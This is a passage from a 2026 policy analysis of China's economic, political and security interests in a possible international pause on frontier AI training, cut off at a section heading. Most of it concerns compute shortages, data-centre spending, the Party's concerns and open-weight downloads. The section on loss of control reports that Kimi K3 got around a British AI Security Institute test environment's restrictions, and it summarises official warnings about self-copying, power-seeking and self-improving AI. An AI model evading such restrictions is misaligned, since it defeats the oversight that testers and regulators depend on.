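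When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it cut prices for developers, but subscribers complained that they reached their limits after a few complex tasks. Huxiu's *KIMI之殇* (2026) describes one developer's test, which found that an old 699-yuan plan had provided 1.94 times as much use as the new one. Much of the problem comes from agents, which use many tokens per task. At the new list prices of 13 yuan per million tokens read and 68 yuan per million written, a task in which an agent read four million tokens and wrote 200,000 would cost about 66 yuan. Three such tasks would cost about as much as a 199-yuan monthly plan.

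This shortage weakens the claim that China could grow by deploying AI during a halt, but it also gives China a reason to want one. Huxiu reports that research and inference compete for the same scarce computing power at Moonshot, so a halt on training could free chips to serve paying customers. The benefit would be smaller if the halt covered only large training runs, since some Chinese laboratories use most of their research compute for experiments. American companies could also move chips from training to inference, and they have many more chips.

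National figures don't show the shortage of computing power. Xinhua puts the utilisation of China's computing facilities at 71.4 per cent, but an idle chip in a small provincial data centre may be too slow, or too far from other suitable chips, to run a model with trillions of parameters.

### Goals beyond today's models

Parts of AI Plus would be harder to achieve with existing models. The State Council's aims include faster "from zero to one" discoveries in science, and the Five-Year Plan calls for intelligent robots in dangerous jobs and in sectors short of workers. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, expects planners to bet heavily on robots and humanoids but warns that this does not guarantee success. A broad training halt would affect the models needed for such work, but a limit on only the largest runs might not affect most of them, because models for protein design or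 robot control can be much smaller than frontier language models.

Chinese companies have larger ambitions. Alibaba's Eddie Wu said in early 2025 that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-like general abilities, was now the company's "primary objective", according to Fortune (2025). That September he gave a speech, which Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* published in full, describing three stages on the way to superintelligence:

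- In the stage he called the emergence of intelligence, AI learns from the written knowledge of humanity and acquires general abilities.
- In the stage of autonomous action, it uses tools and writes software to carry out tasks that people set. Wu placed the industry here in 2025.
- In the stage of self-iteration, it learns from raw data about the physical world, builds its own training systems and improves its own design.

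Wu thought that AI would eventually produce "super scientists" and speed up technological progress beyond what people could imagine. Alibaba sells cloud computing, so a forecast of enormous demand for compute helps its business, but the company was also backing that forecast with a three-year, 380 billion yuan investment plan. Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, also aims to build a model that can train itself, and DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said publicly that he hopes to create AGI.

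A halt would block these companies' main goal. If Wu is right, the calculation above also leaves out most of the cost, because it assumes that better models only widen the range of work AI can do. An AI that sped up research would keep raising growth, so each year of delay would cost more than the one before.

### Is Beijing seeking general AI?

How much such a loss matters to the government depends on whether it shares the companies' goal. Di Dongsheng, a professor at Renmin University who often exchanges views with officials, thinks China is developing AI differently from the United States. In *China's AI Strategy*, an essay of September 2025, he compares the American pursuit of AGI to a Daoist's search for immortality, and Chinese AI to an experienced craftsman, improving one trade at a time in mines, ports, workshops and hospitals. He gives the example of a Chinese firm whose automated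 laboratories run experiments day and night for drug and chip companies. Di suspects that AI will keep approaching but never reach the "singularity", the point at which it surpasses people and improves itself.

Di thinks China cares about the contest. He wants the government to use subsidies and diplomatic pressure to spread Chinese AI abroad, even at a loss, and he acknowledges that companies such as DeepSeek are pursuing general AI. He wrote before the 2026 acceleration that Amodei describes.

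Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology policy, sees Beijing as hedging on AGI. In the DigiChina forum, she notes that the government's 2026 work report doesn't mention AGI and that the Five-Year Plan only encourages exploring pathways towards it. She translates the plan's term as "general-purpose" AI, which sounds less ambitious, but Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026) translates the same phrase as "artificial general intelligence", so the wording is weak evidence. Her point about the work report is stronger, because annual reports show what officials consider urgent.

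Others see signs of a race. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. Chorzempa finds striking similarities between the plan and the American AI Action Plan, including repeated calls to accelerate and language about winning a fierce international competition. CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025) summarises an NBC News article, to which CSET's Helen Toner contributed, that treats Alibaba's embrace of superintelligence as a challenge to the idea that China cares only about applications. The Five-Year Plan also lists a "brain-inspired general intelligence system" among its frontier science projects, which suggests planners are interested in approaches other than large language models.

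On this evidence, Beijing is pursuing general AI as one research goal among many, while some leading Chinese companies treat it as their main goal. Beijing's approach could change if officials came to believe that AI would soon speed up its own development. Arcesati writes in her introduction to Di's essay that Xi Jinping has his own "no less messianic" belief that AI can fix all of China's problems.

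A government that shared Di's doubts would expect a halt to reduce growth only a little, but also to prevent little danger. It would still worry about job losses, but those come from using AI, which a training-only pause would not restrict. If it came to share Wu's expectations instead, it would expect a halt to sacrifice much more growth and prevent much more danger.

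## Data centres and chips that a halt would leave without a use

A halt could also waste money that China has already spent on AI equipment. Economists speak of a stranded asset when something loses much of its value before the end of its planned life because the law or the market has changed. A coal plant that has to close ten years early under a climate law is the usual example. How much a halt would strand depends on what the equipment could do instead of training:

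- Some equipment is useful only for training. A data centre far from any big city can train a model but may answer users too slowly. 郭 (2026), in *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”*, puts the network delay between some regions and Shanghai at up to 100 milliseconds, when the most time-sensitive services need about 5.
- Most AI chips can switch to inference, though often at a loss. Martin Lau of Tencent said the infrastructure the company is building can both train new models and generate tokens, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027*.
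- Some equipment is idle already. A halt would cost its owners only the hope of finding customers who want to train models.

### What China is spending

Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* forecasts Chinese AI capital spending of 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) in 2026, about twice the 2025 figure, and a further 39 per cent rise in 2027. The estimate covers the big internet companies, Huawei, the telecom operators and some smaller firms. US data-centre investment in 2026 will be about $800 billion, so China is spending about 17 per cent as much. Forecasts from the rating agency Moody's give a similar ratio. It expects leading Chinese technology companies to spend $140–165 billion a year in 2026 and 2027, and the six largest US cloud companies to spend more than $785 billion in 2026 (Caixin Global, 2026).

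The gap in buildings and power supply is smaller than the gap in money. Goldman Sachs says this is because data centres cost much less to build in China and the state leads a large part of the investment, including 2 trillion yuan planned for computing networks between 2026 and 2030. At the end of 2025 China had 28 gigawatts of data-centre capacity and the United States had 52, though these figures include ordinary data centres. US companies also build abroad. *8000亿资本开支不是顶*, by 卜, reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that only $581 billion of AI investment will take place inside the United States in 2026. Measured against that figure, China's share rises to 24 per cent.

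ByteDance has the biggest spending plans of the large firms. It was considering up to $70 billion for 2026, up from about $25 billion in 2025, and meant to pay for most of it from profits, according to a summary of Bloomberg's reporting by AESOP Academy (2026). Forkast calls the figure preliminary. Alibaba spent 50.5 billion yuan ($7.5 billion) in the third quarter, 60 per cent more than a year earlier, according to *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026). Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than $210 billion in the same quarter, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

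The three state telecom operators spent 117.5 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, but much of that went on phone and broadband networks. Securities Daily reports that China Mobile spent 15.6 billion yuan on computing, and that China Unicom spent 37 per cent of its total, or about 9 billion yuan. China Telecom nearly doubled its computing investment.

Local governments offer cash, land, subsidies, tax breaks and vouchers for computing time, so their total contribution is hard to calculate. As a rough guide to the scale, Huxiu reports that 128 AI computing projects from the first quarter of 2025, public and private, had a combined budget of more than 430 billion yuan. National funds commit money over many years. Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* lists 344 billion yuan for the third phase of the state chip fund in 2024, 60 billion for an AI fund in January 2025 and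 100 billion for a venture capital fund less than a year later.

### Centres that are already idle

China built much of its spare capacity in a rush after ChatGPT came out. Officials and companies announced more than 500 data-centre projects in 2023 and 2024, and local publications said up to 80 per cent of the new capacity was idle, according to TechRadar's summary of an *MIT Technology Review* report.

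Newer figures are less extreme. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, found that AI computing centres offered 3.8 billion chip-hours in 2025 and customers used 1.4 billion, or 36.8 per cent. Other estimates put average utilisation at about 30 per cent. Zhang Jin of Tencent Cloud gets that figure by multiplying the chips' load, about half of what they could carry, by their efficiency, about 60 per cent of the rated level, so it doesn't mean that 70 per cent of the chips are switched off. A halt would affect only the load. Huxiu counts at least five measures of utilisation, from the share of racks with equipment in them to the share of computing time that earns money.

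The idle capacity belongs mostly to local state companies and small operators. China Mobile says more than 90 per cent of its computing resources are in use, 张 reports in *中国移动上半年营运收入同比下降1.1%，算力业务成增长引擎，AIDC收入大增486%*. 郭 writes that centres with Nvidia or Huawei chips are nearly full, while most of those with lesser brands stand idle. Western China has 33 per cent of the country's AI computing capacity and 11 per cent of the demand. Huxiu's *全国500座智算中心* (2026) describes a western site where less than a fifth of the racks were filled in a new hall for 100,000 Chinese-made chips.

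The government began to intervene in early 2025. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, assessed data centres across the country, tightened scrutiny of projects planned after 20 March and banned local governments from taking part in small ones. It also wanted developers to show a purchase agreement and a minimum rate of use, Malay Mail (2025) reported. Developers have scrapped more than 100 projects since the boom, according to Wang. The authorities are connecting centres into a national network to sell their spare capacity, but network delays and incompatible chips are obstacles, according to Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power*.

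Building has continued despite these measures, with nearly 400 more centres planned or under construction. In November 2026 the state newspaper Economic Daily was still quoting the 36.8 per cent figure, which describes 2025 and so can't show whether things improved in 2026. The newspaper urged officials to require named uses and customers before approving a centre, and to subsidise users instead of builders.

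In 2023 and 2024, local planners expected large numbers of companies to train their own models, so they designed many of the now idle centres for training. Most companies instead wanted existing models, sometimes with fine-tuning. Many of the centres that a halt would have affected most are therefore already idle for lack of demand.

### A worked example

The numbers here are illustrative. A company buys a training cluster for 10 billion yuan and writes it off evenly over five years, so the cluster loses 2 billion yuan of book value a year. Five years is also roughly the period that the investment bank CICC uses for AI equipment, according to Zhitong Finance's *CICC*. A two-year halt then begins. The loss is

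**Loss = 2 billion × 2 years × d × (1 − s × v)**

where d is the share of the cluster that loses its training work, s is the share of that lost work replaced by inference, and v is the value of an hour of inference relative to an hour of training.

| Effect of the halt | No shift to inference | 60% shifts, at equal value | 60% shifts, at 70% of the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole cluster loses its work | 4.0 billion yuan | 1.6 billion | 2.3 billion |
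| Half the cluster loses its work | 2.0 billion yuan | 0.8 billion | 1.2 billion |

If the cluster had been only 30 per cent busy before the halt, the halt would cause at most 1.2 billion of the 4 billion yuan loss, because the owner would have lost the rest anyway.

The result also depends on how fast chips age. Huxiu warns that AI equipment may soon need writing off in under two years, in which case an idle cluster would lose all its value during the halt. But 郭 reports that some high-end chips are so scarce in China that they still sell for 70 per cent of their original price after five years. Their owners could leave them idle for two years and still sell them or use them again. A halt would also keep older chips useful for longer if it delayed larger models that need newer ones.

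A shift of 60 per cent looks plausible for the country as a whole. 郭 puts training at 25 per cent of AI computing, total capacity at 2,185 exaflops (a measure of processing speed) and demand for high-end AI computing in 2026 at about 2,577. If training is also a quarter of demand, stopping all of it would free about 546 exaflops, and unmet demand for other work would use about 294 of those, or 54 per cent. The calculation is rough because much of the existing capacity is in the wrong place or has the wrong chips. 郭 also says demand has recently grown four- or fivefold a year. Even much slower growth would absorb the rest of the freed capacity within two years.

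### Who would lose, and who would resist

Companies whose main business is training new models would lose the most. Zhipu and MiniMax are publicly listed and, like much of the Chinese AI industry, depend heavily on selling shares. Investors buy those shares in the hope of better models, so a halt could cut off the companies' funding while also taking away their main product.

A halt could also leave private start-ups owing money to their investors. Wang found that more than 80 per cent of Chinese venture and private-equity deals let investors demand their money back, with interest, if the company misses a target such as a stock market listing or a level of revenue. In about two thirds of cases the founder is personally liable. A guideline from the Supreme People's Court gives investors six months to claim, so if a halt made several companies miss their targets, many claims could follow at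 once. Founders would therefore have strong personal reasons to oppose a halt.

The large cloud companies could both gain and lose from a halt. Alibaba's division for AI research and applications lost 10.5 billion yuan in the third quarter on revenue of 4.4 billion, while its cloud business made 8.8 billion. A halt might reduce the research losses and free chips for paying customers. But Alibaba's cloud customers include AI laboratories, which would need less computing power for training. The company expects its heaviest spending in 2027 and the first half of 2028, and an early halt would let it cancel some of that. Tencent would find this harder because, according to CFi, it has already signed the long-term contracts it wanted.

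Local governments would probably resist a halt, even though many of their data centres are empty. Higher authorities judge local officials by the amount invested, the number of racks and the rated computing power, none of which depends on finding customers, and the officials usually change posts every three to five years. A halt would remove one of their arguments for building and make it harder to pretend that tenants were about to arrive, and state-owned companies and banks would have to recognise losses they had put off. These officials would have less influence over a treaty than the NDRC, which has been trying to restrain them.

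Chinese chip makers depend less on training than their American rivals do, because their chips are better suited to inference. Demand also far exceeds supply. Huxiu puts SMIC's capacity at 2.6 million AI chips a year and demand for Chinese-made AI chips at more than 4.2 million. If a quarter of that demand came from training and disappeared, orders for about 3.2 million chips would remain, still more than SMIC could fill. The greater threat to Huawei would be that laboratories that stopped training could use their Nvidia chips for inference and buy fewer Ascend chips.

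### Less money at stake, but a chip industry to build

China would lose less money than the United States in a halt because it has spent less, which is one argument for Chinese participation. The loss would be 4 per cent of the purchase price of equipment bought in 2026, or about 37 billion yuan ($5.6 billion) in China and $32 billion for the American companies, if a quarter of that equipment is for training, 60 per cent of the training equipment's work moves to inference at equal value, and the halt takes up two of the equipment's five years. US losses could be much larger, because the six biggest cloud companies have also promised some $820 billion for data-centre leases that have not yet begun. Chinese companies, however, have smaller profits to absorb a loss. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had a combined free cash flow of 170 billion yuan in 2025 and minus 16 billion yuan in the first half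 of 2026.

The usual reply is that China's spending also buys self-reliance. Each order for a Huawei or Alibaba chip helps pay for factory experience, better software and the next design, so China would lose more than the purchase price suggests if the orders stopped. Wang makes a related point about waste in the electric-car industry. About 500 ventures started in China between 2015 and 2019, and roughly 400 later closed, but the price war left survivors that could compete abroad. If the Chinese government sees AI the same way, it might accept a lot of stranded equipment but still object to anything that interrupted the industry's growth.

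If a halt covered only training, the chip shortage would keep chip makers' order books full for some time. Most of the state's own money is in chip making, which a halt would not restrict, since the latest phase of the chip fund is nearly six times the size of the national AI fund. Rhodium Group expects state investment to stay focused on chips rather than frontier laboratories.

Timing could change this. Alibaba expects its own chips to be ready in 2027 for training the largest models, and a halt that year would deprive it of the customers who could test them. If Chinese chip capacity overtakes demand by 2028, as Bernstein's analysts expect, chipmakers would need the orders from AI training as well as the experience it provides. The self-reliance argument is therefore stronger against a long halt than a short one, and strongest against a hardware cap, which would directly limit chip orders.

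## The Communist Party's own reasons to slow AI or to press on

The gains and losses described so far are for China as a country. The Communist Party also wants to stay in power, and that goal can diverge from the national interest. An AI system that made China richer and better armed might still put millions of people out of work, or give a private company influence that officials could not restrain.

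The Party treats its own survival as a matter of national security. The government's 2025 white paper on national security, *新时代的中国国家安全*, has one section on putting "political security" first and another on upholding the Party's governing position and the socialist system. When Chinese officials write that AI threatens political security, they mean, among other things, that it threatens the Party's rule.

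### Jobs

China's leaders don't face competitive elections, but rising living standards are one of their main claims to rule. Urban unemployment among people aged 16 to 24 reached 21.3 per cent in June 2023. The statistics bureau then stopped publishing the figure for several months, and excluded students when it resumed. AI could make youth unemployment worse, because it is good at the office and software work that many of China's roughly 12 million graduates a year hope to find.

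So far the government has tried to create jobs rather than slow AI down. The State Council recently issued a plan for "employment-friendly" development as AI advances. In a Party newspaper article included in the Guangming Online digest *把人工智能能力建设国际合作置于突出位置* (2026), Pu Songtao of a research institute under the industry ministry describes new kinds of AI employment as one of the plan's main tools. Pu proposes sending data labelling and data-centre maintenance work to central and western provinces and giving AI start-ups cheap computing power. Labour law also gives workers some protection. In December 2025 Beijing's labour authorities publicised an arbitration ruling that a company could not lawfully dismiss a worker just because AI had taken over the job.

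A training-only pause would protect workers whom only a better model could replace, but not those whom existing models can already replace. Better models also raise output, as in the earlier growth example, so the Party would be giving up growth to save jobs. It can make the same trade-off through labour law, one occupation at a time, without US agreement.

### Control over information

The most prominent warning about AI and Party rule came on 13 September 2026, the same weekend as Amodei's essay, when Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published a signed article in *China Cyberspace*, the internet regulator's magazine. English-language coverage stressed the danger to the regime. Rao's *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (2026) put that danger in its opening summary, and Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political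 stability* (2026) put it in the headline.

Chen's argument is narrower than that coverage suggests. According to a Chinese summary, *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), political security comes first among six risks, and Chen blames "hostile forces" and people with ulterior motives. They use deepfakes, generated text and automated accounts to produce political rumours cheaply and stir up antagonism, which threatens the country's political system and ideology. Cowhig (2026), in *PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, explains this as a possible threat to the Party's leadership and governing position. That is a fair reading, but the threat Chen describes comes from people misusing AI. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA*, concludes that the Party worries mainly about its grip on politics. The other five risks are broader:

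- cyber attacks
- espionage and leaks of data
- foreign technology restrictions
- disruption of social order
- a change in the nature of war

A minister's signed article carries more weight than a scholar's but less than a law or a speech by Xi Jinping. It normally applies the leadership's line to the minister's own field. In the opening, which Caixin reproduces, Chen calls AI the main battlefield of global technological competition and quotes Xi on keeping the initiative in both developing and governing it. Chen proposes a system to prevent and control risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026).

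A pause on training would hardly reduce the political danger that Chen puts first, because existing models can already produce convincing rumours and fake videos and would stay in use. Chen's second risk, AI-enabled cyberattacks, is a better reason to pause. Chen cites Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as evidence that AI can find software flaws in bulk and link them into complete attacks, which puts China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. A pause would leave those models in place but delay more dangerous ones.

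China's existing information controls also work without limiting training. The rules for generative AI that took effect in August 2023 forbid output that incites subversion, but they exempt research and development that a company doesn't offer to the public. A 2024 technical standard for testing chatbots requires developers to have at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first set and no more than 5 per cent of the second. The limit on the second set stops developers from passing the test with a model that refuses nearly everything.

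### AI that escapes human control

Chinese regulators have taken this danger more seriously each year. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces this change through the national AI safety framework, drawn up under the guidance of the internet regulator. The first edition, in September 2024, said it could not be ruled out that future AI might obtain resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power. The second, a year later, added that this might follow a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, and made preventing loss of control a principle of governance. An expert commentary on the regulator's website linked the principle to threats to human survival.

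The third edition came out in September 2026. It covers autonomous agents, the cyber risks of frontier models and recursive self-improvement, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), which draws on Guardian interviews. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that the edition warns that AI may show a self-accelerating trend. This warning is close to the first of Amodei's two reasons for slowing down. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher who follows Chinese AI policy, sees "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and the Chinese government.

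The framework is guidance and carries no penalties. It identifies risks for companies and regulators to prepare for, and its ideas often appear in later rules. In May 2026 the regulator and other agencies issued guidelines for AI agents that list "operational loss of control" among the security risks. Under the guidelines, developers have to get better at detecting, blocking and reversing improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. Neither document limits how capable a model may be. Chinese systems also pose this danger. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment run by the British AI Security Institute.

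The most authoritative statements on the subject come from Xi himself. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, he said AI must always remain under human control and called for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He also compared AI to a legendary fast horse that should run both quickly and steadily. Xinhua's commentary added that making AI trustworthy did not mean putting it in shackles. By December, a People's Daily article, *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* (2026), was calling safety and control an increasingly important precondition for AI's high-quality development. Officials reading these texts would learn to manage the risk but would find nothing about stopping. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) concludes that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable.

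In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the journal of the Party's Central Committee, published an article on an "intelligence explosion", in which recursive self-improvement would quickly take AI far beyond human ability. Publication there brings the idea to many officials but doesn't make it policy, because *Qiushi* prints articles by scholars as well as leaders' speeches. A leadership that expected an intelligence explosion might want a halt, or it might decide that coming second was too dangerous and press on.

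### Zeng Yi and the scientists

The clearest Chinese case for slowing down comes from Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In February, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) published English excerpts from a People's Daily commentator's interview with Zeng. Zeng distinguishes general AI, a tool at or near human level with broad uses, from superintelligence, which would surpass people in every way and might have its own goals. Zeng thinks today's main method of teaching models human values, which relies on human feedback, will probably fail for superintelligence, and small errors in its goals could then be catastrophic. Zeng concludes that "it is better to slow down a bit" than to end up in irreversible danger.

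Zeng also wants an international institution to coordinate AI governance, and says countries with advanced AI have the greater responsibility for preventing reckless development. That comes closer to an international pause than anything in the official documents. But Zeng worries about superintelligence, and in the interview treats general AI as promising. A limit set below superintelligence would fit this position better than a halt at today's level, and it would leave Chinese laboratories plenty of room to catch up.

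The interview is one scientist's opinion, and China Daily attached a note that the views were not necessarily its own. Still, the state-run newspaper chose to print it, and a commentator from the Party's main newspaper asked the questions. In *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, the blogger logogram suggests that prominent Chinese scientists avoid contradicting the Party but have considerable freedom where the leadership has not settled on a view. Many also speak in Chinese to Chinese audiences, so they are probably not just trying to reassure foreigners.

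Other scientists are less committed to slowing down. Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed the 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause on training models larger than GPT-4. In 2025 Huang favoured speeding up defences, comparing AI to a spear that people should counter with stronger shields rather than blunt. Zhou Bowen, who runs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, wants safety and capability to advance at the same rate. Zhou's rule would imply a slowdown if safety research fell behind, but it sets no limit in advance.

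The Party may also have its own reasons to fear a loss of control. Yuval Noah Harari argues in *Nexus* (2024) that an AI would find it easier to seize power in a dictatorship, because it would need to manipulate only one suspicious leader. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia, by contrast, argues in The News International's report that central control over infrastructure and companies may help China respond to an AI disaster faster than the United States could. Both could be right, since central control can also speed up action based on bad information.

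### Reasons to press on

Growth, like jobs, matters to the Party because officials can take credit if AI Plus raises incomes, and people will blame them if a pause slows the economy. Earlier estimates suggest that a short training halt would reduce growth only slightly, but local officials have already promised their superiors a great deal from AI.

AI also helps the Party watch its own members. Cowhig (2026), in *AI Enlisted in PRC Efforts at Anti-Corruption, Oversight Expansion*, translates an article by Lü Jingsheng that supports using AI against corruption, and describes how Party and state discipline bodies at various levels already use it. Automated audits could let the centre see local spending without relying on local officials' reports. Cowhig adds that the results depend on who controls the data and who decides what counts as suspicious. An official who controlled both could protect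 friends and investigate rivals.

Censors have similar hopes. *源清流清乾坤朗* (2026), a commentary in *China Cyberspace*, describes AI as both a new technical support for governing the internet and a new test. The same software that helps a dissident write a hundred versions of a banned post also helps a censor recognise them. A training-only pause would let both keep their current tools. The Party would lose only future improvements, and it might not mind if its opponents lost them too. A hardware cap would be worse for the Party, because the state would then have to compete with companies for the scarce chips it needs for surveillance.

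Self-reliance may be harder to give up, because Xi has made it a political promise. Chen Yixin called for greater technological self-reliance and better defences against sanctions in an earlier article on Xi's security doctrine, *Fully Implement the Overall National Security Outlook*. In September 2026 *Qiushi* promoted an article by the professor Chen Kaihua on how AI is changing research, in a notice that connects the subject to China's hope of overtaking its rivals by a different route (*《求是》发文探讨人工智能引领科研范式变革*, 2026). The preface to the 2025 white paper describes the Chinese people as fighting since the Opium War to save their nation from ruin. Leaders who tell their country's history this way would find it hard to accept permanent second place in an agreement proposed by Americans, although their control of the media would help them present a less humiliating deal as a success.

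### The campaign against technology companies

The Party has slowed down China's technology companies before. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, publicly criticised China's financial regulators. Within two weeks they stopped his finance company, Ant Group, from raising more than $34 billion in a stock market listing. In April 2021 the competition authority fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan. That July regulators removed the ride-hailing company Didi from app stores, days after it had listed in New York, and the government banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects. In August it limited children to three hours of online games a week.

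The campaign was expensive. Alibaba's shares lost about four fifths of their value between October 2020 and October 2022, though the general slowdown and fears about American listing rules also contributed. Officials had ordinary reasons for much of the campaign, including risky lending, careless handling of data and unfair treatment of competitors. But they also brought down a billionaire who had challenged them, and they wiped out most of the tutoring industry because they thought it necessary. Their treatment of the tutoring companies is evidence against the claim that Beijing could never order its AI laboratories to stop.

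The reversal began in April 2022, when the Politburo promised to support internet companies, less than 18 months after regulators stopped Ant's listing. The economy grew by only 3 per cent that year, against a target of about 5.5. Regulators fined Ant 7.1 billion yuan in July 2023, which most investors took as the end of the crackdown. In February 2025 Xi met leading entrepreneurs in Beijing, including Ma and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. By then the government needed private companies for growth and to compete with the United States in technology.

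Three differences make the campaign a poor model for an AI pause. First, most of its targets were consumer businesses, and the government was increasing its funding for chips at the same time. China's leading AI companies are now among the businesses it wants to encourage. Second, Beijing acted alone, so it could choose the targets and stop when the economic damage grew, whereas a treaty would bind it even in a recession. Third, it could punish Alibaba without worrying that an American rival would use the interruption to gain a military advantage.

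The Party also found less damaging ways to control private companies. State investors took 1 per cent stakes in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba, and the ByteDance stake came with a seat on the subsidiary's board. If officials worry that an AI laboratory is becoming too powerful, they can take a similar stake and let it go on training models. The reversal also gives American negotiators reason to doubt that a Chinese limit on AI would survive the next slump if it rested only on the Party's fear of its own companies.

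### Control at home or an international pause

The Party can deal with most of these dangers by itself.

| The Party's concern | What it can do at home | What a training-only pause with the United States would add |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | Restrict dismissals, create jobs, slow adoption in some occupations | Protection for work that existing models can't do |
| Political rumours and deepfakes | Censor, label and license | Very little, since existing models are good enough |
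| Powerful private companies | Fines, state shareholdings, control of licences | Little, though inspections would let officials watch laboratories more closely |
| Loss of control over Chinese AI | Rules for agents, tests, limits on training | Less pressure on Chinese laboratories to take risks |
| Loss of control over American AI | Better defences | Limits on the systems themselves |
| Attacks using American AI | Better defences | Delay before stronger models arrive |

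The case for an international pause therefore rests mainly on the last two rows. Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese leaders see a 10 per cent chance of an AI crisis serious enough to threaten Party rule, with 4 percentage points coming from China's own systems and 6 from American ones. Domestic rules that halved the Chinese part would remove 2 points. A pause that halved the American part would remove another 3, which would justify some sacrifice. If leaders instead thought 9 of the 10 points came from Chinese systems or misuse at home, the same pause would remove only half a point.

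Beijing's actions suggest that it has concentrated on the domestic part. *以网络安全法治护航人工智能健康发展* (Zou 2026), a legal scholar's article in Guangming Daily, describes the recent changes. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, has an article on AI that commits the state to supporting algorithms, training data and computing power, and to strengthening supervision. The amended law also raised the maximum fine for the most serious security failures to 10 million yuan, which is small next to Alibaba's fine of 18.2 billion yuan. In September the Supreme People's Court told judges that AI companies should generally be liable only if they were at fault. Strict liability, under which developers would pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, would put more pressure on them.

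Another advantage of domestic control for the Party is that it involves no foreigners. An international pause would need some way to check Chinese data centres, and the Party is secretive about much less sensitive places. It might accept inspections in exchange for similar access to American laboratories, but that would be a bargain between governments rather than a response to its fears about Chinese society.

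Hengesbaugh, in *Why runaway AI development does not serve China's interests*, thinks the Party's dislike of trouble gives Chinese developers a reason to be careful, because they could face punishment if an agent broke into a government computer or produced forbidden information. This is a better argument for caution than for a pause, because a developer can avoid most of that trouble by testing agents properly and restricting what they may do.

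Stricter rules at home could nevertheless make Beijing more interested in a pause. Chen's article calls for faster legislation on AI research, development and use, and a foreign ministry official said in August that work on a broader AI law was speeding up. If such a law stopped Chinese laboratories from running their most dangerous training experiments, they would fall further behind American laboratories still free to run them. The Party would then have a reason to ask Washington for the same limits.

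## Open-weight models as a source of influence and income

Many Chinese laboratories publish the weights of their models, the trained parameters that anyone can download, run and adapt. The leading American companies mostly keep theirs private. Publishing has won China users and goodwill abroad. A pause could protect or destroy that gain, depending on whether the agreement limits only training or also the release of weights.

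### Downloads and use in 2026

Wang Weiming of the industry ministry announced on 20 July that Chinese open-source language models had passed 10 billion downloads worldwide, according to People's Daily Online's *中国、AIオープンソースLLMの世界累計ダウンロード数が100億回を突破* (2026). Global Times repeated the figure in September in its reply to Amodei, and People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026) still cited it in late November. By then it was probably out of date, since Alibaba's count for its Qwen models alone had risen from 3 billion in August to more than 4 billion.

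Independent counts are lower. Most use data from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading language models there. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* summarises a study of popular new models in 2025. *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), from China's trade promotion council, CCPIT, gives Hugging Face's own figures for the largest developers.

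| Count | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Lambert and Brand, November 2023 to March 2026 | 1.15 billion | 723 million |
| The Decoder, 2025 | 2.7 billion | 1.7 billion |
| CCPIT, 2026 up to the summer | Qwen: 2.05 billion | Google: 418 million; Meta: 227 million |

The totals differ because they include different models, and the official one probably also covers other websites, such as Alibaba's ModelScope. None of them measures the number of users. In Lambert and Brand's data, any request for a model's files counts as a download, so an automated test that fetches a model every night adds 365 downloads a year, while a company that fetches a model once and uses it to serve a million customers adds only one.

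Among Hugging Face models of known size, those with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83 per cent of downloads and those with more than 100 billion for 1 per cent, according to Wallstreetcn's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*. Download figures therefore mainly reflect which small models developers build into their software, and are weak evidence of demand for the large Chinese models that compete with Claude or GPT.

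Usage figures are better evidence on the large models. OpenRouter lets developers send requests to many companies' models. People's Daily reports that Chinese models processed 119.1 trillion tokens there in the week of 9 to 15 November, their 29th week in first place. That is 17 trillion a day, about 3 per cent of the 500 trillion that models process daily in China. OpenRouter's customers can easily switch to a cheaper model, so Chinese models probably do better there than among large companies with long contracts. Even so, China leads in open-weight models on all these measures.

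### What China gets for giving models away

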